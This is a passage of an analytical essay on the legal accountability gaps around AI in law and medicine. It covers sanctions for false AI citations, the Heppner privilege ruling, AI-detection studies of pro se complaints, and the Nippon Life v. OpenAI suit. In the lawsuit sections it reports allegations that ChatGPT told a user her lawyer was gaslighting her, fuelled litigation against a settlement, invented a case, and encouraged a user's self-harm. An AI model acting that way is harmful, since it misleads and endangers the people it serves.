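In Langham's figures, the share of cases with a fine fell by half and the share with a disciplinary referral fell by more than two thirds. This counts against her conclusion that judges have run out of patience. The mix of lawyers and self-represented litigants barely changed, so it can't explain the fall. Some of the fall may disappear once judges finish the 2026 cases, since courts often order the lawyer to explain herself first and decide on a penalty months later.

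Judges treat self-represented litigants and lawyers differently. In a May 2026 snapshot of Charlotin's database, none of the 27 latest US entries for self-represented litigants lists a monetary penalty, and most record a warning. Nine of the 18 latest entries for lawyers list a sum of money.

### Fines for carelessness, suspensions for lying

Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 listed a payment above one dollar. These payments include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The median was $3,000, or ten hours' earnings for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The database marks 116 of the entries as involving a professional sanction, but Vaquill's count does not separate suspensions from milder measures.

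The suspensions with published explanations mostly involve dishonesty. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer found false citations in his own filing before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. The state suspended him for a year and a day, and he had to serve 90 days of it. A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) describes this as possibly the country's first suspension partly over AI use.

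In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed $2,500 fines and a six-month suspension in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief. The suspension led the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend one of the lawyers from practising before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security for the same six months (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane, 2026).

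A lawyer who is candid about a mistake can avoid any penalty. In August 2026 a federal judge in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review (Choe-Groves, 2026). She cited his explanation and his "appreciation for the gravity" of the mistake, but warned him that another incident in the case might bring sanctions.

This leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes, and a prompt correction limits the harm. But it also means that courts punish lying about a mistake more heavily than the original failure to check, so a lawyer who skips the check and plans to apologise if anyone notices runs a fairly small risk.

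A lawyer who files false citations may put her client at greater risk than herself. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. Such awards give opponents a financial reason to check citations, in addition to the chance to discredit the other side.

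### Whether sanctions have lowered the rate

New cases appeared to be falling by late 2026. Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide figures as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The fall may be partly an illusion, because decisions often reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an estimated total of 712 cases at the end of December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used an October 2026 version of the database with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so the pre-2026 total had grown by almost a third since December. If late additions raised the count for the third quarter of 2026 by 25%, it would exceed the current count for the first quarter.

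There is no sign that false AI citations are becoming less frequent in Britain. A tracker of suspected and confirmed UK cases listed 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Growth in AI use, by contrast, could make any real fall in the count understate the improvement. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students hired by firms for the summer, had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. If the number had risen by 10% between the first and third quarters of 2026, the drop from 462 cases to 376 would be a fall of about 26% per AI-assisted filing, compared with 19% if use had stayed the same. Opponents, judges and software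 have probably also become better at spotting invented cases, which would make the count understate the improvement further.

Misdescribed real cases, which are replacing invented ones, may be harder to spot. Calvert (2026) cites a February decision in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that many filings now attribute invented quotations or legal claims to real cases. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. An opponent can discover an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to see that the lawyer has misdescribed it.

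Even if the rate has fallen, sanctions may not be the reason. Self-represented litigants are a rough comparison group, because they mostly get warnings and have no licence to lose. If the threat of sanctions had made lawyers more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen. In Langham's figures it hardly changed, from 40% of the two groups' combined total in 2025 to 39% in the first seven months of 2026. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because lawyers' AI use may have grown faster than other people's, and her count ends early in the third quarter.

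Some judges have concluded that mild penalties don't deter lawyers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 Indiana decision in which the court increased its sanction because earlier, lighter ones elsewhere had failed. Liu and colleagues consider sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. The unevenness probably weakens deterrence, because a lawyer who reads about the cases can see that broadly similar mistakes led to a $110,000 penalty in one and a warning in another.

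AI companies can also learn little about their products from sanctions. The tool is unidentified in 466 of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries. ChatGPT is the most common tool among the rest, but roughly 30 to 40 entries list a product sold to lawyers.

### Breaches that stay inside the office

Both sides and the judge receive a copy of every brief, and anyone can look up the cases it cites. A prompt containing a client's medical history goes only to the provider. If a lawyer approves an agent's letters without reading them, the log looks much the same as if she had read every word.

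Suppose lawyers make 1,000 false citations and 1,000 improper disclosures to AI tools in a year, and outsiders notice half of the false citations but only one in 500 of the disclosures. The public record would then contain 500 false citations and two disclosures. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of published cases which duty lawyers break more often.

The same problem affects estimates of how rare false citations are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares the documented cases with the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 and gets a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio notes that this includes only false citations that someone caught. The denominator is also too large, because many cases end before anyone files a brief that cites legal authorities.

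One confidentiality case did become public in November 2026. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department's internal ethics office had referred two of its lawyers for potential bar discipline. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, one had uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform. Two of the documents were under a protective order, a court's instruction to keep material secret, and other records contained employees' personal details, including medical information. The other lawyer had misled a court about invented quotations.

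The office's summary says that someone detected the first upload but doesn't explain how. The most likely explanation is the department's monitoring, since no opponent or judge could have seen the upload. A large employer can monitor what its staff send to outside websites, but a sole practitioner has nobody to do this for her. If she discovers her own mistake, she has to decide whether to report it to the client.

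Charlotin's database would not include a leak like this one unless it also involved invented material, so it cannot show how often regulators discipline lawyers for AI-related disclosures. It includes failures of supervision only when they led to a false citation. In May 2026 a federal court in Maine required a firm to adopt new procedures and certify them, and the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. A failure of supervision that produced a bad contract or a misleading letter to a client would probably never come before a judge.

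Supervision can also fail between firms. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware court discovered on its own that a brief cited false authorities. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

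Even fewer outsiders can notice AI errors in medicine than in law. No opponent routinely reads a physician's notes, and a patient harmed by a wrong AI suggestion may know only that the diagnosis was wrong. If the patient complains, a medical board can discipline the physician for substandard care without asking whether software contributed. The databases of false citations cover courts and tribunals, so they don't show how often boards discipline physicians for relying on AI. In Utah's pilot, the state would have most of this information itself, because Doctronic must report how often reviewing physicians disagree with its system.

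### Policies, training and reputation

Defenders of advisory opinions can reply that the opinions work mainly through means other than sanctions. A bar association publishes an opinion, course providers teach it, insurers ask about it, and firms write it into their policies to keep their clients. On this view, most lawyers who follow the guidance never appear in any database.

The best evidence of how the duties are enforced comes from a case in which a law firm's policy failed to prevent a breach. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's business court, opponents found invented quotations in a January 2026 brief from Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa reports that the firm already required an experienced lawyer to check AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The judge found that these safeguards were exceptional circumstances and did not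 hold the firm jointly responsible, but ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500 himself.

That decision gives firms a practical reason to adopt the policies and training that ABA Opinion 512 expects of their managers. It also gives reason to doubt how much the training achieves. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, led training there and had taken several courses himself. Yet while testing an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, he left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking them himself. After the opponents complained, he removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

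This also limits what surveys of firms' readiness can show. Richards, Layton & Finger would have scored highly on a survey about written policies and training, as would the firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which also had a written verification policy. To learn whether policies work, a researcher would have to check a random sample of each firm's filings, including ones no opponent had challenged, and compare firms with and without policies.

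Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed suspected or confirmed AI errors. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only 11 had more than 25. This pattern fits the idea that guidance works through institutions, since large firms are more likely to have policies and staff who check citations. But small firms make up much of the American profession, and Pfefferkorn could not compare error rates because she had no figures on how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size filed.

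She also notes that the problem persisted despite ethics opinions, training courses and individual judges' orders about AI. The ABA published Opinion 512 in July 2024, and US cases rose from 37 that year to 524 in 2025. But AI use was also growing quickly, and the number might have been even higher without the opinion. No state can serve as a clean comparison, because lawyers everywhere could read the opinion and the news about *Mata*.

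Damage to a lawyer's reputation depends on clients finding out, and some judges now make sure they do, as the Cleveland judge did. Of the 18 latest lawyer entries in Charlotin's May snapshot, three record an order to notify or serve the client. Publicity does not stop every lawyer. Five in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days, though he may have filed some of those briefs before any court criticised him.

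Insurance is the most promising of these routes for breaches that outsiders can't see, because an insurer can ask for information before anything goes wrong. An insurer could require a firm to show that its agents can't send email without approval, or to provide a sample of the logs when the firm renews its policy. A disciplinary office usually sees such records only after a complaint. The argument would be much stronger with claims data showing that firms whose insurers ask for this information make fewer mistakes with AI.

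## What is lost when the user has no licence

An insurer can question a law firm about its AI agents because the firm wants insurance against its own mistakes. A layperson who asks a chatbot about being fired or having chest pain has no insurer asking questions and no licence at risk. The company that runs the chatbot has no professional licence either, so the ethics opinions bind neither of them.

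### The same question asked twice

Suppose a warehouse dismisses Rosa a week after she complains about unpaid overtime. It offers her $6,000 to give up all her claims and gives her ten days to decide. She once altered a timesheet, and nobody else knows.

She could take the offer to a lawyer who uses AI for research and drafting, or type the same story into a consumer chatbot. The chatbot might give her the same advice within seconds, and it might be right, but nobody would owe her the duties a lawyer owes a client.

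| | Through a lawyer who uses AI | Directly to a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The lawyer must protect what Rosa says and vet the AI provider | The provider's privacy policy and general privacy law apply |
| Privilege | It generally keeps her messages to the lawyer out of court | Probably none |
| Competence | The lawyer must know the subject and check the output | Rosa checks the output herself |
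| Supervision | The lawyer must supervise staff and tools | Nobody with legal training reviews the answer |
| Conflicts of interest | The lawyer must turn her away if the firm represents the warehouse in the dispute | The same product may be advising the warehouse |
| Mistakes | The lawyer must tell a current client about a material error | No professional rule requires anyone to tell her |
| Complaints | Disciplinary office, malpractice suit | Provider's support desk, consumer protection agency, lawsuit |

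Competence is probably the biggest loss. An employment lawyer would know that federal law limits private waivers of overtime claims, and would ask Rosa what else she had signed. Rosa can't easily tell what is missing from the chatbot's answer. The lawyers who reviewed chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues worried most about such gaps, where the chatbot never prompted the user for an essential fact.

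A person who sues without a lawyer takes on some of a lawyer's duties. Williams points out that in New York, anyone who signs a court paper makes the same certification as an attorney, and a court can sanction a self-represented litigant whose review was inadequate. He found no research on whether such litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

The lack of a conflict check matters less for an ordinary answer. When a warehouse worker asks a chatbot about a severance offer, a manager may have used the same chatbot to write it, but the model earns no fee and may never process the two conversations together. The risk would grow if the provider earned money from one side, for example by selling advertising to employers.

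A provider might also discover that its model had been giving the wrong filing deadline for months. The provider would have the conversations and could work out which users had relied on the answer, but unlike a lawyer, it would have no professional duty to tell them.

A patient who asks a chatbot about a swollen calf loses similar protections. Nobody examines the leg, adds the conversation to a medical record or phones the next day, and no medical board can investigate the answer.

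### Protections that remain

Rosa still has a contract with the provider. The provider's terms and privacy policy describe how long it keeps her conversations, whether it trains on them and when it discloses them. But the provider wrote the contract, and such terms commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of answers and limit the damages a user can recover.

If the provider breaks its privacy promises, the Federal Trade Commission can treat that as a deceptive practice. Some state laws add rights, such as California's right to have a company delete personal information. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that HIPAA doesn't, and lets consumers sue. These laws protect Rosa's data, but they give her much less protection from bad advice.

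The provider's own policies can also help by making the model suggest seeing a lawyer or urge someone to call an ambulance. But the provider can change these policies at any time, as Anthropic did with its restriction on legal advice.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Confidentiality is easily confused with privilege, but a provider can keep its privacy promises and still have to hand over a conversation when a court orders it to. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered whether privilege covered a user's conversations with an AI assistant, and wrote that the question appeared to be new nationwide.

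Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude, Anthropic's publicly available chatbot, to prepare reports on the facts, the law and a possible defence. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Prosecutors accuse him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty.

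Attorney-client privilege requires a communication between a client and a lawyer that they intend to keep confidential, and do keep confidential, for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing, and perhaps all three:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect and train on users' inputs and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
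- Heppner did not communicate with Claude to obtain legal advice. The judge called this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used it in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to, so what mattered was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers. In a footnote, the judge added that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into the chatbot, he had waived the privilege over it. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could therefore lose the email's existing privilege.

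Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff limited it to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, or that would reveal the lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them.

The ruling's reasoning on confidentiality is its weakest part. Email services also store messages and may disclose them to the authorities, yet the ABA's ethics committee accepted in 1999 that email offers a reasonable expectation of privacy. A better way to distinguish the two is that an email company carries a client's message to the lawyer, whereas Claude was the final recipient of Heppner's message. That distinction returns to the ruling's first ground, that no lawyer took part.

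### Facts that might change the result

An instruction from a lawyer would be the most useful change. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this passage as an invitation to lawyers. But Rakoff did not have to decide the point, so a lawyer who relies on it takes a risk.

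According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limited government, the court also did not decide how a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would affect the result. Stronger terms would help with confidentiality, but the software would still not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore warns that the reasoning extends to some business products that let employees ask legal questions. It suggests setting up such chatbots as agents of the company's lawyers, who would oversee their use.

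A self-represented litigant may be better protected than Heppner was. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs his case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented party's work with ChatGPT. The federal civil rule on work product covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so the party need not be a lawyer. A litigant generally loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it, and using a chatbot does neither.

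The Colorado court in *Morgan v. V2X* took a similar view a month after *Heppner*, although it ordered the litigant to name the tool. These rulings don't strictly contradict Judge Rakoff's, because he was deciding a criminal case in which the defendant had lawyers. But he also rejected an earlier New York ruling that a client's own preparation could be work product even if no lawyer directed it, and that disagreement could affect civil cases too.

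The underlying dispute is whether a chatbot is a tool or someone to talk to. The Michigan court treated it as a tool, so typing into it was like writing private notes. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes the other side and defends *Heppner*. Judge Rakoff thought that calling Claude software would not have helped Heppner's privilege claim, because using a word processor isn't privileged either. He is right about privilege, but for work product the comparison favours the user, since notes for a lawsuit stay protected when somebody types them in an online document.

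Whether work product protects Rosa's chat could depend on when she wrote it, because the doctrine covers only material made in anticipation of litigation. On the day the offer arrives, she may just want to know whether $6,000 is fair. Even privilege would not let her hide the altered timesheet if the warehouse's lawyer questioned her about it under oath, because privilege protects communications and not the facts in them. By telling the chatbot about the timesheet, she risks creating a dated, written confession that the other side can demand.

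### A privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege". He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Many people already confide in chatbots this way. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on the growing number of people whose private chatbot conversations have been disclosed in court.

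The best argument for a privilege is fairness. Someone who can pay a lawyer can admit an awkward fact, learn how much it matters and plan accordingly, and the law protects that conversation. Someone who can afford only a chatbot must be just as candid to get useful advice, but what they tell it can be used as evidence.

*Heppner* quotes the main objection, from the law professor Ira Robbins, that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. On this view, the privilege is granted in exchange for those duties, so a provider that accepts none of them has not earned it for its users. This is a persuasive reason not to copy the existing privilege, but it is harder on the user, who loses the protection despite having no say in what duties the provider accepts.

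A broad privilege would also hide evidence from people whom a user has harmed. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reported on 5 December that a federal judge in California had ordered the release of a user's chats. The user had killed eight people, six of them children, in British Columbia in February. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the conversations secret. Attorney-client privilege generally survives the client's death, so an equivalent for chatbots might have kept these records from the families unless a court applied the exception for communications that further a crime. It would also have protected OpenAI from evidence about its own product.

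A narrower rule could address much of the fairness argument. Courts could follow *Warner* and protect what self-represented people prepare for their own cases, which requires no new privilege. This rule would not cover health questions, or legal questions from people who don't yet expect a lawsuit.

### How many people ask

OpenAI said in January 2026 that, by its own count, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure doesn't distinguish questions about stretching from questions about chest pain. Court filings provide a more detailed measure for legal help.

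*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented litigants' share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had long been about 11% and rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, which flagged 18% of those from early 2026.

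Some coverage, including MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, has applied this 18% to filings by self-represented people. But the sample also includes lawyers' complaints, and probably too many of them, because the archive it came from has relatively few self-represented cases. With 200 complaints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 24%.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 12,842 federal complaints about civil rights and certain statutes, all from self-represented plaintiffs. He scored each complaint on three features associated with AI text: sentences of similar length, words that language models favour, and a varied vocabulary. He then calculated the share of complaints that scored above a threshold. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of earlier complaints that passed the same threshold. The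 share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, and by 4.3 points among those on court forms.

The highest figures come from state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a November 2026 study that calibrated its detectors with filings in which judges had found invented citations. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) gives the results for Santa Clara County, California.

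| Study | Complaints | Signs of AI | Evidence on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal, including lawyers' | 1% in 2023, 18% in early 2026 | 1 flag in 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, self-represented, free-form | 13.9 points above the earlier level | 10.3 to 15.4 points with other thresholds |
| Stanford study, in Focal News | Santa Clara County, self-represented | 19% in 2024, 72% in 2026 | Calibrated on nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations |

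These numbers don't measure the share of people who had AI write their complaint. Shah and Levy counted a complaint if the detector gave any positive probability of AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of academic abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. Detectors can also miss a lot of AI text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

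The Georgetown response also objects that detectors disproportionately flag people who aren't native English speakers, many of whom represent themselves. Only one of the 800 older complaints was flagged, which partly answers this objection because those were real legal documents. But the sample included so few self-represented people that their error rate could still be higher. The detector's settings may matter more. According to Stanford HAI, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on how the researchers configured it.

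AI drafting may not explain the whole rise in self-represented cases. In Cohen-Sasson's data, such filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so the additional cases make up about 35% of the new total. A far smaller share shows signs of AI, so those cases would not account for the whole rise even if none of them would have been filed without AI. But a chatbot can persuade someone to sue, or explain how, and leave no trace in the complaint.

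### Whether the help improves results

ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study that found self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, before chatbots existed.

The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged look more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended earlier, and their plaintiffs did not win more often. Chatbots may produce polished complaints that lack substance, or they may attract people whose cases were weaker from the start. Flagged complaints came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample, who may have made mistakes that a repeat litigant would avoid.

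Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those resolved within 180 days, dismissals by judges rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%. Because the number of cases grew so much, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. If AI brought some of those plaintiffs to court, it helped them obtain something, even though the odds in each case barely changed.

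Experiments can separate a tool's effect from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had a language model, while a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

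People often left out important symptoms, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues similarly that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well models help lay litigants, because these people describe their problems very differently from lawyers. A bar exam question gives a chatbot all the relevant facts, but Rosa might never mention the arbitration agreement she signed on her first day.

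People may also trust the advice too readily. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 participants, in which people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The experiments did not measure whether following the model's advice would have been a mistake.

### Lawsuits over health advice

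Several recent lawsuits allege serious harm. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung arteries. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

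In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. In *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*, Austin (2026) reports that a lawyer compared this step to the early tobacco and asbestos litigation. The comparison is premature because coordinating cases does not decide whether the claims are true. The pastor, for example, would have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the chatbot. Legal advice has also led to lawsuits, including one against OpenAI by the insurer Nippon Life.

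Lawsuits can show that a type of harm is possible, but not how common it is, because people have no reason to sue when a chatbot tells them in time to go to hospital.

### Whether an imperfect adviser beats none

Many people have no professional to ask. In the United States, about 75% of the 20 million civil cases that reach state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford University (2026). The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the country could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036.

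Defenders of chatbots object to comparing them with a careful lawyer when the user would never have had one. The news site TechSpot reports that Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit sees "great promise" in the technology for access to justice. Dan Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford court study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints "relative to not having much access to legal knowledge at all".

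They are right about the comparison, but the real alternative is seldom no help at all. People search the web, ask a relative, visit a court's self-help centre or phone a nurse. In the British experiment, the models did no better than what people would otherwise have used.

Whether imperfect advice helps also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose good advice leaves a person better off by *G* than no advice would, bad advice leaves her worse off by *L*, and a share *e* of the advice is bad. On average she gains if (1 − *e*)*G* is greater than *eL*. If one answer in ten is bad, she gains on average as long as the harm from bad advice is less than nine times the benefit of good advice.

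A tenant who receives eviction papers and does nothing will usually lose by default. Even a clumsy response, filed on time, gets her a hearing, and a judge may let her correct it. Here *G* is large and *L* is usually small, so a chatbot that makes mistakes could easily be worth using. A man with a swollen calf and shortness of breath can go to an emergency room instead of asking a chatbot, and false reassurance could kill him. A chatbot would need a very low error rate before he could reasonably rely on it to rule out an emergency, though one that told him to go at once would help him greatly.

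Rosa's question falls between these cases. She loses little if the chatbot wrongly tells her that the offer looks low and that a legal aid office can review it before the deadline. But if it wrongly tells her to sign, she may not be able to undo the mistake. A model that gives good advice on what to ask a lawyer can therefore still give poor advice on whether the user needs one.

Some of the burden also falls on other people. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry may need a judge's attention or a reply from an opponent who is paying a lawyer. But cases were not taking longer to finish, so the courts seemed to be coping up to that point.

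Better evidence may come from Los Angeles, where Stanford University researchers and the county's Superior Court plan real-world trials of AI that flags errors in eviction cases, along with referrals to legal help and redesigned notices. Such trials can show whether tenants respond on time and keep their homes more often, which neither a detector nor a lawsuit can show. Tenants can also complain to the court about a tool that the court itself runs.

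## Ways to place duties on the AI provider

A court can fix a tool it runs, but not the commercial chatbot that Rosa might ask about her $6,000 offer. Lawmakers and regulators have four main ways to put duties directly on the company behind that chatbot.

| Route | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed-practice law | Anyone doing work reserved for licensees | Stop, or get a licence | Prosecutors, regulators, courts, sometimes private plaintiffs | It is unclear when software practises a profession |
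| Statutes on chatbots | The companies each statute names | Specific limits, such as never claiming to be a therapist | A state agency or attorney general, sometimes users | Vague wording and free-speech challenges |
| Licensing the company | Companies that apply | Conditions attached to the licence | The licensing regulator | Companies that need no licence stay outside |
| Consumer protection law | Almost every business | No misleading claims or unfair practices | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), often consumers | It sets no professional standard for advice |

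### Unlicensed-practice law and legal software

Unlicensed-practice laws apply to people and companies outside a profession, so they can reach an AI provider that the profession's conduct rules cannot.

Some states once reserved very little legal work for lawyers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the licensing law protected litigants from "the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began competing with lawyers for legal work outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

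In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and contracts from a user's answers, had broken the state's ban on practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside.

The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2007 against the owner of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The website worked out which property a debtor could protect from creditors and supplied the legal citations, and its owner advertised the site's expertise. This went beyond the clerical work of copying a debtor's answers onto a form.

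North Carolina reached a compromise after a long dispute between its state bar and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. A 2016 statute allows such websites if the company has a lawyer licensed in the state review every template and does not disclaim liability. This approach would be hard to apply to chatbots because they write a new document each time, so there is no template for a lawyer to review.

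A private plaintiff must also show that the software harmed them. In 2023 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm could not show that the product had injured it.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

On 4 March, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT's legal help to one woman had cost the insurer about $300,000. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes the suit as apparently one of the first to accuse an AI company directly of practicing law without a license.

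According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer stopped her benefits in November 2021, she sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up her claims in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case permanently. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and he replied that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case.

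The judge refused in February 2025, ruling that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added the insurer to that case. Nippon Life attributes many of her filings to ChatGPT, including 21 further motions in the first case and 44 motions and similar papers in the second. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist but that ChatGPT summarized when someone later asked about it.

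The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $10 million in punitive damages on top of its costs, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

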